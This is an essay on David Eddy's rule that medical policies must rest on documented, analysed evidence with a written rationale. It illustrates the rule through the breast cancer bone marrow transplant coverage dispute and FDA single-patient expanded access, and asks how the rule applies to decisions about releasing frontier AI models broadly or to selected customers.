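# Documented evidence for frontier AI deployment decisions: Eddy's policy principles and the case for individual latitude

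## Eddy's rule for medical policies and the freedom left to individual doctors

David Eddy is an American physician and mathematician who helped found evidence-based medicine, the movement to base medical decisions on research instead of habit and authority. In 1990 he set out a rule for medical policies. He used "policy" to mean a general instruction that settles in advance decisions that doctors and patients would otherwise make one by one, such as how often to screen women for cervical cancer or at what blood pressure to start a drug. Eddy wanted people who wrote a policy to identify, describe and analyse the evidence, decide whether it justified the policy, and write down why. Other founders of the movement worked on decisions about individual patients, and left doctors more freedom.

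Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face similar decisions. They choose whether to release a new model to the public or only to a few selected customers, and their evidence about what may go wrong varies in quality. Whether Eddy's rule can govern those choices, and whether a public release should meet a different standard from a limited one, depends a good deal on the problem Eddy wanted the rule to solve.

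### What Eddy found in the 1970s

In the fall of 1974, Eddy had to give a talk on how physicians make decisions. He had dropped out of a heart surgery residency to take a doctorate in engineering mathematics. He chose mammography as his example because Betty Ford, the US president's wife, and Happy Rockefeller, the vice-presidential nominee's wife, had just been diagnosed with breast cancer. He planned to draw the decision tree he assumed their doctors had used, a diagram showing the choices and the probability and value of each outcome. Eddy (2011) recalls in *The Origins of Evidence-Based Medicine* that he found very few numbers, no formal rationale and blatant errors of reasoning.

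Mammography was fairly new, so Eddy turned to the treatment of ocular hypertension, which doctors had used for more than 75 years. Ocular hypertension is raised pressure inside the eye, and doctors treat it to prevent glaucoma, which destroys sight. Tens of millions of people were receiving the treatment. Eddy found eight controlled trials, all very small and poorly designed, and in six of them the patients got worse with treatment. He then tried a formal analysis of another treatment, but the experts he consulted told him there was not enough evidence to do one, and he concluded that medical decision making "was standing on Jell-O".

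The trials were too small and too badly designed to settle whether the treatment helped or harmed, even though six of the eight suggested harm. The finding was that doctors were treating people by the million with a confidence that the research did not support. This account is Eddy's own, given more than thirty-five years after the event, and he has an obvious stake in it.

The editors of JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, offered to print the part of Eddy's paper on ocular hypertension but advised him by telephone to leave out his wider claim that many common treatments lacked good evidence. He withdrew the paper. His report on mammography, however, reached the National Cancer Institute, which was working with the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, to decide which screening tests to pay for. Eddy built a mathematical model for them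 between 1976 and 1978, and the American Cancer Society then asked him to help rewrite its guidelines for cancer screening.

Those guidelines appeared in 1980, after two years of work. Eddy wrote a preamble that set four requirements: there must be good evidence that a test reduces illness or death, the medical benefits must outweigh the risks, the cost must be reasonable for the benefit, and the recommended action must be practical. The resulting recommendations upset people. The society now recommended a Pap smear for cervical cancer every three years, and it opposed mammography screening for women under 50 and chest X-rays to screen smokers. Eddy gave well over a hundred speeches in the next few years to defend the guidelines and the methods behind them.

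The first of the four demands is stricter than it looks, because it concerns illness and death themselves. Much medical research instead measures surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the results that matter, such as blood pressure for heart attacks. A treatment can improve a surrogate outcome and leave the patient no better off. Eddy later wrote the same distinction into the criteria insurers used to decide what to cover.

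### The rule of 1990

Eddy read textbooks and journals to find out what doctors were working from, if not from evidence and numbers, and he found thousands of simple if-then rules. He saw why doctors liked them, since a rule of thumb spares a physician from having to think through the evidence and make a hard trade-off every time. But he complained that the rules of that period simply appeared, on the unstated ground that they were accepted practice. In a 1982 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he called them "clinical policies". He counted maxims, dicta, indications and contraindications among them along with formal guidelines, so the term includes rules that no committee drafted.

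Eddy worked out the method in a series of 28 JAMA articles. In the March 1990 article, he argued that changes in how people design policies could affect the quality and cost of care more than all the new treatments of the past or next decade. He reasoned that a new treatment helps the patients who receive it, while a change of method alters policies that guide hundreds of thousands of decisions about every kind of treatment and test, for decades.

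The rule itself comes from the same article. Policymakers should tie a policy to experimental evidence and not to current practice or the beliefs of experts. "The pertinent evidence must be identified, described, and analyzed", in Eddy's words; the policymakers must then determine whether the evidence justifies the policy, and they must write a rationale. (Later accounts reproduce the passage with "guideline" in some places and "policy" in others. Little hangs on this, since Eddy used policy as the wider term.)

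Under Eddy's rule, what a policy demands must match what the evidence can support. The rule sets no minimum strength of evidence and does not require a randomised trial. Most of the difficulty is in matching the policy to the evidence, because a committee can carefully collect and tabulate studies and still recommend more than the studies support.

The written rationale is for people who did not help make the policy. Eddy (1990), in an April article on policy statements, wrote that a policymaker's first obligation is to design a policy that will improve patients' lives, and the second is to present it so that others accept it and apply it correctly. He listed accuracy, accountability, predictability, defensibility and usability as the aims of such a statement, and he judged them from the perspective of the practitioners, patients and payers whom the policy would affect. The Institute of Medicine's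 *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (1990), a report by a US advisory body to a new federal health agency, criticized existing guidelines for contradicting one another without explanation and for not fully disclosing the evidence, the participants and the methods. No independent body existed to certify that a guideline was sound.

### From the question to the review

By the late 1980s the method had a settled order, and Eddy was teaching formal methods like it to medical specialty societies in workshops. The designers first define the question by stating the population, the treatment, the alternative they will compare it with, the outcomes that matter, the period over which they will count them, and the setting of care. For ocular hypertension, they might ask whether pressure-lowering drops, compared with regular check-ups alone, reduce loss of vision over ten years in adults with raised eye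 pressure and undamaged sight who are treated in ordinary clinics. If they asked only whether the drops work, they would let in studies that measured only eye pressure.

Next the designers search the literature for relevant studies and read each one to establish exactly what it shows about their question, which may not be the question the study was designed to answer. If several studies are relevant, the designers combine the results, for instance by meta-analysis, a statistical method of pooling. They summarise the evidence in tables, draw up a balance sheet that compares the benefits, harms and costs, and only then conclude which practice is preferable. They write the guideline and its rationale, and other people review each of the previous steps before anyone uses the guideline.

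The conclusion comes late because a committee that begins with its answer will usually find some studies to cite for it. A reviewer who can see every step, rather than only the finished text, can also find a trial that the search missed, a study that the designers misread, or a harm left off the balance sheet.

All this is slow, and it depends on someone having produced evidence. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in November 1989 partly to support guidelines. The Institute of Medicine reported that the agency planned to spend about $2 million of its nearly $100 million for fiscal year 1990 on guidelines. Most of the agency's work went into learning more about the effects of treatment.

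### Sackett's definition and Eddy's objection

Eddy had used the phrase "evidence-based" in speeches since at least 1985 and in print in 1990, but it reached many doctors through the physician David Sackett and his colleagues, who put "evidence-based medicine" in the title of a 1992 JAMA paper about how to teach medical practice. Their subject was the care of individual patients. In 1996 they defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use" of the best evidence available at the time in making decisions about those patients. According to *Exploring the impact of providing evidence-based medicine training to service users*, the definition rests on the doctor's own expertise, the best available clinical evidence, and the patient's situation, rights and preferences.

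Individual latitude here means a practitioner's freedom to combine research with judgement and a patient's wishes in a single case. A doctor who knows the trials of a drug may still withhold it from a frail patient who already takes six others, or from one who would rather accept the risk than the side effects. The trials give an average over their participants, but the doctor can see how a particular patient differs from them, and the patient can refuse treatment.

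Eddy objected that the definition gave "considerably more power to subjective judgment" than he would accept in criteria for guidelines and other policies. He wanted to distinguish two activities that now shared a name. A good argument for doing so is that policy writers never meet the patients, so they have no private knowledge of the case to weigh against the research. Their appeals to expertise therefore come close to the old appeal to accepted practice.

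The eye treatment shows that policies and individual decisions can be hard to separate, because doctors prescribed it to one patient at a time, yet tens of millions of people received it. Eddy could say that individual judgement, without evidence, had become a policy that no one had justified. Sackett could reply that those doctors failed his test too, since they did not explicitly use the best evidence. Both answers hold, and neither allows doctors to use their latitude as a reason to skip the research.

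In 2005 Eddy proposed defining evidence-based medicine, in both its branches, as a set of principles and methods to ensure that, "to the greatest extent possible", medical decisions, guidelines and other policies rest on good evidence of effectiveness and benefit. Under this definition, decisions about one patient and policies for thousands should rest on the same kind of evidence. The qualifying phrase allows for differences of degree, since a committee with two years can do things that a doctor with twenty minutes cannot.

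### Standards, guidelines and options

Eddy sorted policies into three grades by how much freedom they leave doctors. Under the definition that the Institute of Medicine took from him, a practice policy is a standard if its health and economic consequences are known well enough to make meaningful decisions and patients are virtually unanimous about whether they want the intervention. A guideline requires a similar understanding of the outcomes, but only an "appreciable but not unanimous majority" has to prefer the intervention, or prefer to avoid it, according to the National Academies' *Definitions of Key Terms*. An option makes no recommendation and only describes what is available. Hall (1991), in *The Defensive Effect of Medical Practice Policies in Malpractice Litigation*, reports that Eddy expected few standards and many options, because so little was known about outcomes and about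 what patients wanted.

*Different Levels of Practice Recommendations* (2006), a US government health page, shows how the grades work in a clinic. Doctors must follow a standard in virtually all cases and document the reason for any exception, such as withholding aspirin from a heart attack patient because of an allergy. They depart from guidelines fairly often because circumstances or preferences differ. The page's example of a guideline is the use of a class of blood-pressure drugs to slow kidney disease in people with diabetes. Doctors choose freely among options. The page replaces Eddy's requirement of near-unanimity among patients with unanimity among experts, which is a weaker safeguard against the habit he set out to break.

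A less flexible rule needs stronger evidence because policymakers need a good idea of how often the rule fails before they take away doctors' discretion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule covers 100,000 patients and is wrong for 5 per cent of them. If doctors must follow it without exception, 5,000 people get the wrong treatment. Now suppose doctors may depart from the rule, and that they spot four in five of the patients it does not suit but also depart by mistake for 2 per cent of the others. They wrongly follow the rule for 1,000 patients and wrongly depart from it for 1,900, so discretion reduces the total errors to 2,900. If the rule is wrong for only 1 per cent of patients, discretion raises the total from 1,000 to 2,180.

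Doctors had their own reasons to prefer latitude. The American Medical Association spoke of "parameters" rather than "standards" because a parameter, in the words of its executive James Todd, quoted by Hall, "builds a fence around a subject with a lot of room inside". The Institute of Medicine was more exact, asking that guidelines themselves identify warranted exceptions to their recommendations, with leeway for clinical judgement, patients' preferences and the equipment and staff available. Such exceptions are part of the policy, so a reviewer can check them like the rest of it.

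### Frontier AI, broad release and bespoke deployment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that develop them. Before anyone outside the company can use such a model, somebody has to make a deployment decision, which allows a particular group to use the model under certain conditions. These conditions include safeguards, which limit what the model will do or who can use it. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Safeguards can fail, for example through a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past them.

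In a broad release, the company offers the model on standard terms to the general public or to any paying customer, and it knows little about most of the people who will use it. In a bespoke deployment, it gives the model to named or vetted users, often with safeguards or terms specific to them. For example, a company might let a security firm use a model to look for flaws in software while withholding the same abilities from everyone else. The broad release is analogous to a medical policy and the chosen customer to an individual patient, though whether a release counts as a policy is debatable.

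AI companies also produce documents that can serve as a written rationale. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The difference matters under Eddy's rule because a developer can fill a system card with test results without arguing that they justify the release. Test results also raise the problem of surrogates, since a score from before release stands in for what will happen once people use the model and may not match it.

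Eddy wrote his rule for policies, not for decisions about individuals, so extending it to every AI deployment needs an argument. *Evidence-Based Medicine (EBM) as a Model With a Short History* observes that people commonly present evidence-based medicine as a model for policymaking, but admiration for medicine does not justify the extension. Even within health care the transfer is open to question, and a Norwegian case study, *Evidence-based medicine*, examines whether a method for the care of individual patients is the right tool for health policy. A better argument starts from Eddy's reasons for making the rule strict, which are that a policy repeats one choice across many people who have little chance to correct it, and that others must be able to check it. These reasons also give reason to apply the rule to AI deployments that share those features. For other deployments, the company should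 still do what Sackett asked of individual doctors and explicitly use the best available evidence.

Eddy's wording yields four questions to put to every case, medical or AI:

1. Did the decision-makers identify the evidence? They should have searched for what bears on the decision, including whatever tells against it, and described what they found.
2. Did they analyse it? A list of trials or test scores is only the raw material. Someone has to work out what each result can show and weigh the benefits against the harms.
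3. Did the evidence justify the decision? The test applies to the decision that they actually took, for these patients or users and under these conditions. Good evidence for a narrower decision is not enough.
4. Did they write a rationale? It should set out the evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion in a form that others can check, and it should date from the time of the decision. An explanation written afterwards may be honest, but it is weak evidence of what the decision-makers relied on.

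## Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer: a coverage rule under pressure

For about twenty years Eddy was chief scientist to a committee that advised the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association on which new treatments its member insurers should cover. Eddy recalls that the most serious test of the committee's criteria was a breast cancer treatment that consisted of very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. Insurers applied the criteria and refused to pay. Women who expected to die without the treatment sued them, juries and legislators sided with the women, and most insurers began to cover it. Randomised trials then found that women who had transplants lived no longer than women who did not.

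### How the treatment worked and why doctors believed in it

Higher doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells, but they also kill the stem cells in bone marrow that make blood. Without those cells a patient can die of infection or bleeding, which limits the dose. Transplants allowed doctors to exceed this limit. They collected stem cells from the patient's hip bone or bloodstream and stored them. They then gave her drugs at two to ten times the usual dose, enough to destroy her marrow, and returned the stored cells through a drip so that the marrow could regrow. If the marrow did not regrow, she would probably die within weeks or months, according to *When There Are No Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lerner and Robertson, 2006). The drugs could also damage the heart, lungs and liver.

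Doctors first used the treatment on women with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. Only about a quarter of them live for five years. The early results looked dramatic. *High-dose combination alkylating agents with bone marrow support* reported a small trial in which 12 of 22 women had a complete response, meaning that doctors could find no remaining cancer, after a median of 18 days. But median survival did not improve, and only three of the women were still in remission after 16 months. *High-dose therapy*, an account of a later meeting, records that the oncologist William Peters of Duke University described a group with poor prospects, of whom 20 per cent were alive and free of disease at five years. It also records that the treatment had killed 18 per cent.

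Oncologists counted tumour response, a surrogate outcome, because they could see tumours shrink within weeks. High-dose chemotherapy could shrink tumours without lengthening lives in two ways. A few resistant cells, too few for a scan to detect, might survive and grow back. The treatment might also kill enough patients to cancel out what the others gained. An article on CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, defended complete response as a surrogate by arguing that it is necessary, though not sufficient, for long-term disease-free survival. If so, doctors could double the number of complete responses without increasing the number of long-term survivors.

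The early studies also lacked a proper comparison group, and many admitted only women whose tumours had already shrunk under ordinary chemotherapy. Such women tend to do better whatever treatment they get next. In a later American trial, 310 of 553 women responded to the first round of drugs. A study of those 310 alone would show better survival than a study of all 553, even if the transplant did nothing.

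Hospitals offered the treatment anyway. Regulators had already approved the drugs for cancer, so doctors could raise the dose without new trials, and patients did not need the legal exception required for unapproved drugs. The difficulty for patients was finding someone to pay the bill, which was commonly between $150,000 and $200,000.

### Five criteria for coverage

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had asked Eddy in 1984 to help it decide when insurers should cover a new technology. Together they wrote five criteria, which individual insurers still publish, among them Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts in its *Medical Technology Assessment Guidelines* and BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee in its *Technology Evaluation Criteria*:

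1. The technology must have final approval from the appropriate government regulators.
2. The scientific evidence must permit conclusions about its effect on health outcomes.
3. It must improve the net health outcome, so that its benefits outweigh its harms.
4. It must be as beneficial as any established alternative.
5. People must be able to get the improvement outside research settings, under the usual conditions of medical practice.

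The Massachusetts insurer requires a technology to meet all five criteria. Its examples of health outcomes are length of life, ability to function and quality of life, but not tumour response. The second criterion, which decided the transplant case, is that the evidence must allow a conclusion. A treatment that works can still fail this criterion if nobody has done the right study.

Eddy (1992), in *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplantation*, reviewed the published research on metastatic disease and found no randomised trials. Only one study had its own control group, and in that study the transplant and conventional treatment had "virtually identical outcomes". The association's own evaluations in 1988, 1990 and 1994 were all unfavourable to the treatment, according to Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010), in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*. The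 association did not publish the 1994 evaluation, so patients and doctors could not check it, although Eddy's rule calls for a written rationale that outsiders can check.

In 1995 analysts at ECRI, a non-profit body that assesses medical technology, read 1,544 articles and found 40 usable studies of the transplant, with 1,017 patients, according to Lerner and Robertson, who worked there. The analysts compared these with 35 randomised trials of ordinary chemotherapy in similar women. The transplant patients did no better on any measure except tumour response, and their median survival was shorter. In 31 studies that reported early deaths, an average of 10.5 per cent of patients died soon after treatment. Many articles listed women who had died of the treatment within 30 days as "unevaluable patients". Lerner and Robertson concede that comparing groups from different studies is a weak method.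 Later trials confirmed that the transplant had no clear benefit, but not that it shortened life on average.

### Refusals, lawsuits and state laws

By then the insurers were losing in court. In 1990 Pamela Pirozzi, whose doctors had told her that a transplant was her best chance of living more than a year, sued the insurer that had refused to cover it.

A federal judge ruled for her. The judge reasoned that if plan members had to wait for statistical proof that satisfied every expert, they would be "doomed to receive medical procedures that are not state of the art" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer*).

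Nelene Fox's case frightened the industry. Fox, a Californian, learned in 1991, at 38, that she had breast cancer, and chemotherapy did not stop it from spreading to her bone marrow. Her health plan, Health Net, called the transplant experimental and would not pay for it. Friends and neighbours helped raise $212,000 and Fox had the treatment, but she died in April 1993. That December a jury took three hours to find unanimously that Health Net had broken its contract in bad faith, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Health Net Ordered to Pay $12.1 Million* (1993). The jury then added $77 million in punitive damages, for a total of $89.1 million. Health Net's lawyer put the company's net worth at $57 million, according to Deseret News' *Jury Awards $89.1 Million Over Denial of Transplant* (1993).

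Instead of paying that sum, Health Net settled the following April on confidential terms, and analysts thought it had set aside about $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Settles Lawsuit Over Denial of Cancer Treatment* (1994). The Fox family's lawyer said that since the verdict, other insurers had changed their minds about some 65 women he represented.

The verdict is weak evidence about whether the treatment worked. Hoff (1994) notes in *BMT* that Fox's policy specifically listed bone marrow transplants as a covered service, and her lawyer argued that Health Net had refused in order to save money. A second California case concerned the principle more directly. In 1994 a jury awarded Judith Schoenburg $312,000 from Blue Shield of California because the company had acted unreasonably in adopting a blanket policy of refusal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury Awards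 $312,000 to O.C. Cancer Patient*. The jurors objected, by ten votes to two, to the insurer deciding every woman's case in advance. Schoenburg had received the transplant and believed it had saved her life. About six months later Blue Shield began to cover the treatment for women who met certain conditions.

Insurers also had trouble finding witnesses. Lerner and Robertson report that eminent oncologists testified for the patients, while equally eminent sceptics declined to testify for the insurers. The insurers often had to rely on their own medical directors. Few of these directors were cancer specialists, and jurors had reason to distrust them.

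In 1994 the US government also ordered every health plan for federal employees to cover the transplant, and 11 states eventually passed laws requiring coverage. Minnesota's bill appeared days before a committee deadline and passed amid emotional debate and heavy press attention, according to *GAO Surveys Insurers and Breast Cancer Treatments*, an article from the Association of Community Cancer Centers. A year after the law passed, the Minnesota Health Technology Advisory Committee still said, in *High-Dose Chemotherapy with Autologous Bone Marrow Transplantation*, that only randomised trials could show whether the treatment improved survival with acceptable levels of illness and death.

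The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, asked 12 insurers why they now paid for the transplants. They cited the preliminary clinical evidence, but also fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, according to *Health Insurance* (1996). The GAO estimated that the number of women treated each year rose from 522 in 1989 to about 4,000 in 1994. The state laws may have contributed less to the rise than their critics supposed. Researchers surveyed the ten Massachusetts hospitals that performed the transplants and found no significant increase after that state's law took effect, CancerNetwork reported in *Mandated ABMT Coverage May Not Lead to More Procedures*. However, their figures ended in 1995, the year after the law.

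Estimates of the total vary. Mello and Brennan put it at more than 41,000 patients in the 1990s in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (2001). The patient advocate Musa Mayer put it at more than 20,000 American women in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (2005). Howard and colleagues counted 15,847 transplants that US centres reported to a registry between 1994 and 2005. The registry believed it captured about 60 per cent of such procedures, which would mean some 26,000 in those years. Thousands of women had the treatment before 1994, so Mayer's figure is a safe minimum, and the true American total was probably above 30,000.

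### What the trials found

Fewer than 10 per cent of the women who had the transplant in the 1990s were in a randomised trial, according to Howard and colleagues, so very few of them helped to establish whether it worked. A woman who joined a trial had an even chance of getting ordinary chemotherapy, while a woman who stayed out could be sure of the transplant if her insurer would pay. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a history of the episode, asked Oncology News International in *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* why a patient would enter a trial if oncologists call the treatment her best hope and she can already have it. Staying out made sense for each woman, but it delayed an answer that later patients needed.

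In 1995 Werner Bezwoda, an oncologist in Johannesburg, published the first results from a randomised trial, and they were favourable. The trial involved 90 women with metastatic disease. More than half of those who had the transplant showed no remaining tumour, compared with 4 per cent of the others, and they survived for 90 weeks, compared with 45. Bezwoda reported no deaths from the treatment. The next year the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's evaluation turned positive.

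In May 1999, Bezwoda reported another success at the annual meeting of American cancer specialists, where researchers from the United States and Europe reported no survival benefit. The contrast led an international team to audit his records in Johannesburg. Lerner and Robertson report that none of the participants had signed a consent form, and investigators concluded that Bezwoda had fabricated data in both trials. The journal retracted the 1995 paper in 2001. Eddy's criteria could not protect against this fraud, because reviewers working from published papers must assume that the patients existed. But the reviewers could still have asked for more than one trial of 90 women before changing their minds.

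In *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation*, Stadtmauer and colleagues (2000) reported the largest trial in metastatic disease up to that time. They enrolled 553 women, gave them all ordinary chemotherapy, and then randomly assigned 199 of the 310 who responded. After three years, 32 per cent of the transplant group and 38 per cent of the group that continued with conventional doses were alive, a difference that was not statistically significant.

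Peters himself led a trial in women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes but had not spread further. He and his colleagues assigned 785 women to the transplant or to a lower dose of the same drugs that did not require one (Peters, Rosner and colleagues, 2005, *Prospective, randomized comparison of high-dose chemotherapy*). Five years later, 71 per cent of each group were alive. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women, or about one in twelve if the groups were of equal size, and the lower dose killed none.

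Defenders replied that the trials in metastatic disease were too small to detect a modest benefit. *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011) addressed this objection by pooling the records of 866 women from six trials. The transplant delayed the disease, with women going a median of 11.0 months before their cancer progressed or they died, against 8.3 months with ordinary treatment. Median survival was 2.16 years against 2.02, a gap of about seven weeks that could be due to chance. An insurer that accepted delayed progression as a surrogate for survival would have approved the treatment on this evidence. The analysis did not rule out a small gain in survival, since the estimate ranged from a 25 per cent reduction in the rate of death to a 2 per cent increase, but it made the large benefit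 that patients had hoped for very unlikely.

Doctors and patients responded quickly to the trial results. Howard and colleagues found that the number of transplants fell below a fifth of its peak within a year of the May 1999 meeting, and that it fell as fast in states that required coverage as in other states. Aetna, a large insurer, did not withdraw coverage until May 2000, after most of the decline. The trial results ended the practice after ten years in which coverage refusals and critical reviews had failed to do so.

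### The patients' case

The women who demanded transplants had a better argument than the outcome suggests. In the trials that Berry and colleagues pooled, women on ordinary treatment lived for a median of about two years. The National Cancer Institute's main trial in advanced disease, announced in 1991, was expected to take four years. A woman who waited for its result would probably die before it came, so a rule that made her wait for evidence amounted to a refusal.

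She also had reason to think the gamble was a good one. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1994 that some doctors put the chance of survival with a transplant as high as 20 per cent, and the risk of dying from the treatment at 5 per cent or more. With standard chemotherapy, 2 to 4 per cent of women whose cancer did not respond to hormones survived long-term, according to *NCI's Initiatives to Save the Breast Cancer ABMT Trials*, from the Association of Community Cancer Centers. Many people would accept the risk on those figures. The lack of trials did not mean that the treatment failed, and some of the country's best-known oncologists recommended it. The company that told her the evidence was inadequate also had a financial interest in her accepting that judgment, because it would save $150,000. Mayer recalls young women who said they wanted their children to know they had done everything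 they could, a reason for treatment that does not depend on survival figures.

The argument is weak because of what the women had been told. The 20 per cent figure came from selected patients without a fair comparison, and ECRI heard from women whose doctors had presented the transplant as their last hope without explaining its dangers. A patient's right to take a risk is worth much less if her doctor misdescribes the risk. After two friends had the treatment, Mayer came to think that conventional care might have given them longer lives and gentler deaths.

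There was also little basis for individual latitude. Supporters of the transplant often said that some subset of women benefited, but ECRI looked for such a subset in 1995 and could not find one. Berry and colleagues later had better data and found only weak signs of benefit in women under 50 and a few other groups, of a size that chance often produces. No doctor in 1992 could have known which patients to exempt. The only remaining ground for an exception was the patient's own wish, which the criteria did not allow for.

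### Did the refusals make the trials possible?

Eddy grants that many insurers gave in, but he argues that by refusing coverage for several years they "enabled initiation of controlled trials" that eventually showed the treatment to be ineffective. If he is right, the insurers' refusals in the early 1990s were hard on the women they turned down but spared many later patients a useless and dangerous treatment.

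Some evidence supports this. In 1991 Blue Cross Blue Shield agreed to pay for patients in the National Cancer Institute's trial, which planned to recruit 1,200 women at 40 centres. Company officials said that no private insurer had funded experimental research before, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). If the company had already been paying for every transplant, it would have had less reason to make this offer, and patients less reason to accept it.

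But insurers also obstructed the trials. Only 15 of the 70 Blue Cross Blue Shield plans joined the project to fund trial patients, according to the Association of Community Cancer Centers, and in the early 1990s insurers began to write policies that excluded any treatment given in a trial. By 1996, many insurers were increasingly paying for transplants outside studies while refusing to pay for women who joined one, as an official of the National Cancer Institute complained in CancerNetwork's *More Insurers Covering ABMT, Despite Lack of Efficacy Data*. Researchers also ran trials in Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany, and refusals by American insurers cannot explain those trials.

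Eddy's claim is plausible for the start of the American trials but much weaker for their completion. Peters's trial and the six that Berry and colleagues pooled needed 1,651 women in total, and American doctors treated about 4,000 in 1994 alone, so there was no shortage of patients. Eddy also helped to write the criteria he is defending.

A different coverage rule might have served both purposes. The health programme for US military families paid for the transplant only if the patient enrolled in a randomised trial, according to GAO, and New Hampshire's law also made coverage depend on joining a trial. ECRI recommended in 1995 that doctors confine the treatment to randomised trials. Under such a rule, a woman would have had a real chance of getting the transplant at her insurer's expense, and her result would have helped show whether it worked. But a random draw would have decided whether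 she got what her doctor called her best hope, and many women avoided the draw when they could.

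## Unapproved drugs for single patients: exceptions with paperwork of their own

Unlike the women who sought bone marrow transplants, a patient who wants a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved must join a clinical trial or obtain a legal exception. The main exception is expanded access, also known as compassionate use, in which a doctor gives an investigational drug (one still in testing) to a patient who has run out of other options. The purpose is to treat the patient rather than to test the drug.

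Doctors obtained unapproved drugs informally until 1987, when the FDA wrote rules for treating large groups and allowed emergency use for individuals without setting criteria for it. Critics complained that policies were inconsistent and favored some categories of patients, and in 1997 Congress put expanded access into law. Unguided discretion was poorly supported by evidence, and it was also unfair because access still depended on a patient's disease and on how sophisticated the hospital was. That unfairness was part of the reason the FDA issued its present rules in *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009).

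Some groups told the FDA that patients with no alternative should have almost unrestricted access once a drug had passed phase 1, the first small safety trials. Others wanted no access until researchers had finished phase 3, the large trials that companies rely on when they seek approval. The FDA instead made the required evidence depend on how many people would take the drug.

### How the evidence rises with the number of patients

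The eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, lists three criteria that every request must meet. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. The potential benefit must justify the potential risks, and those risks must not be unreasonable for someone with that disease. Access must not interfere with trials that could lead to the drug's approval. The applicant must also submit a rationale that either lists the treatments doctors would ordinarily try first or explains why the new drug is preferable to them.

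For a single patient, the doctor must also determine that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the FDA must determine that the patient cannot get the drug through a trial or an existing access programme. The regulations require enough pharmacology and toxicology evidence to conclude that the drug is reasonably safe at the proposed dose, but they don't require any particular phase of trials. The evidence needed is ordinarily what the FDA would want before a trial of the same size, which for one person could, in principle, be little more than animal studies.

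The second tier covers intermediate-size groups. The FDA must find enough evidence of safety to justify a trial in about as many people as will receive the drug. It must also find at least preliminary clinical evidence that the drug works, or evidence of a plausible pharmacological effect.

Widespread treatment use, the third tier, requires much more. The company must be actively seeking approval, and it must either be testing the drug in a controlled trial designed to support that approval or have finished all its trials. If the disease is serious, the FDA ordinarily expects phase 3 results, though compelling results from phase 2, the mid-sized trials that look for early signs of benefit, can be enough. If patients are likely to die within months, the FDA needs only a reasonable basis to conclude that the drug may be effective and would not expose them to an unreasonable and significant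 risk.

The required evidence therefore rises with the number of patients and falls with the severity of their disease. But the regulations set no numerical limits for the tiers, and a drug that no company is developing for the disease generally stays in the middle tier however many people take it.

The number of patients matters, even though each one faces the same gamble, partly because evidence is more useful when more people can benefit from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors plan to give 10,000 people a drug that kills one in ten of them and helps nobody. Without a trial, 1,000 people die. About 25 people would die in a trial that gave the drug to 250, but its results could prevent most of the other deaths. For a single patient with months to live, no trial could produce results in time to help. Larger programmes are also more likely to draw patients away from trials, as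 FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) points out.

The rules are also meant to stop single exceptions from growing into an unjustified policy, as the treatment of ocular hypertension did. When the FDA receives many similar single-patient requests, it may ask the company to apply for a group instead, and the group must then meet the higher standard. As a group grows, the FDA may ask the company to move to the third tier. This safeguard depends on the agency's attention, because the regulations allow but do not require the FDA to make these requests.

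### A single-patient request, step by step

Suppose an oncologist is treating a man with a rare tumour that has kept growing despite every approved drug. She has read about a drug in trials, but he lives too far from the hospitals running them. She must first judge whether the drug is likely to be riskier than the tumour. She may have little evidence to use, because most of what the company has told the FDA about the drug is confidential.

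She then asks the company, which can refuse because the FDA cannot compel it to supply an unapproved drug. Since 2016, however, federal law has required companies to publish their policy on such requests. If the company agrees, it normally gives her a letter of authorization, which lets the FDA consult the company's file on how it makes the drug and what toxicology tests have found. The doctor then has to supply only the information about her patient.

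She does this on Form FDA 3926, which the agency estimates takes 45 minutes. She describes the patient's history and previous treatments, the reason for using the drug, the dose, the length of treatment and how she will monitor him. Columbia University's *Expanded Access Use of Investigational Drugs and Biologics*, a checklist for its staff, also lists a cover letter and the doctor's CV.

An institutional review board, the committee that protects people in medical research, must approve the treatment before it starts. A trial would require a majority of the board to meet, but for a single patient the doctor can tick a box on the form to ask that the chair or another designated member decide alone. The doctor must also obtain the patient's informed consent. The FDA's template for the consent form states that the agency has not approved the drug, that the patient's condition could get worse,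 and that the drug may have unknown side effects.

The FDA has 30 days to object to a doctor's request and can let treatment begin sooner. It may disagree with the doctor because it has seen results from other patients that she has not, and it usually cannot share them with her. The doctor must put her reasons in writing, but she may be unable to check the evidence behind a refusal.

In an emergency, the doctor can explain by telephone how the case meets the criteria, and the FDA can authorize treatment during the call. She must report the use to the review board within five working days and agree to send the FDA the paperwork within 15. She can therefore write her rationale after treatment begins, but she must first give her reasons to someone outside the hospital.

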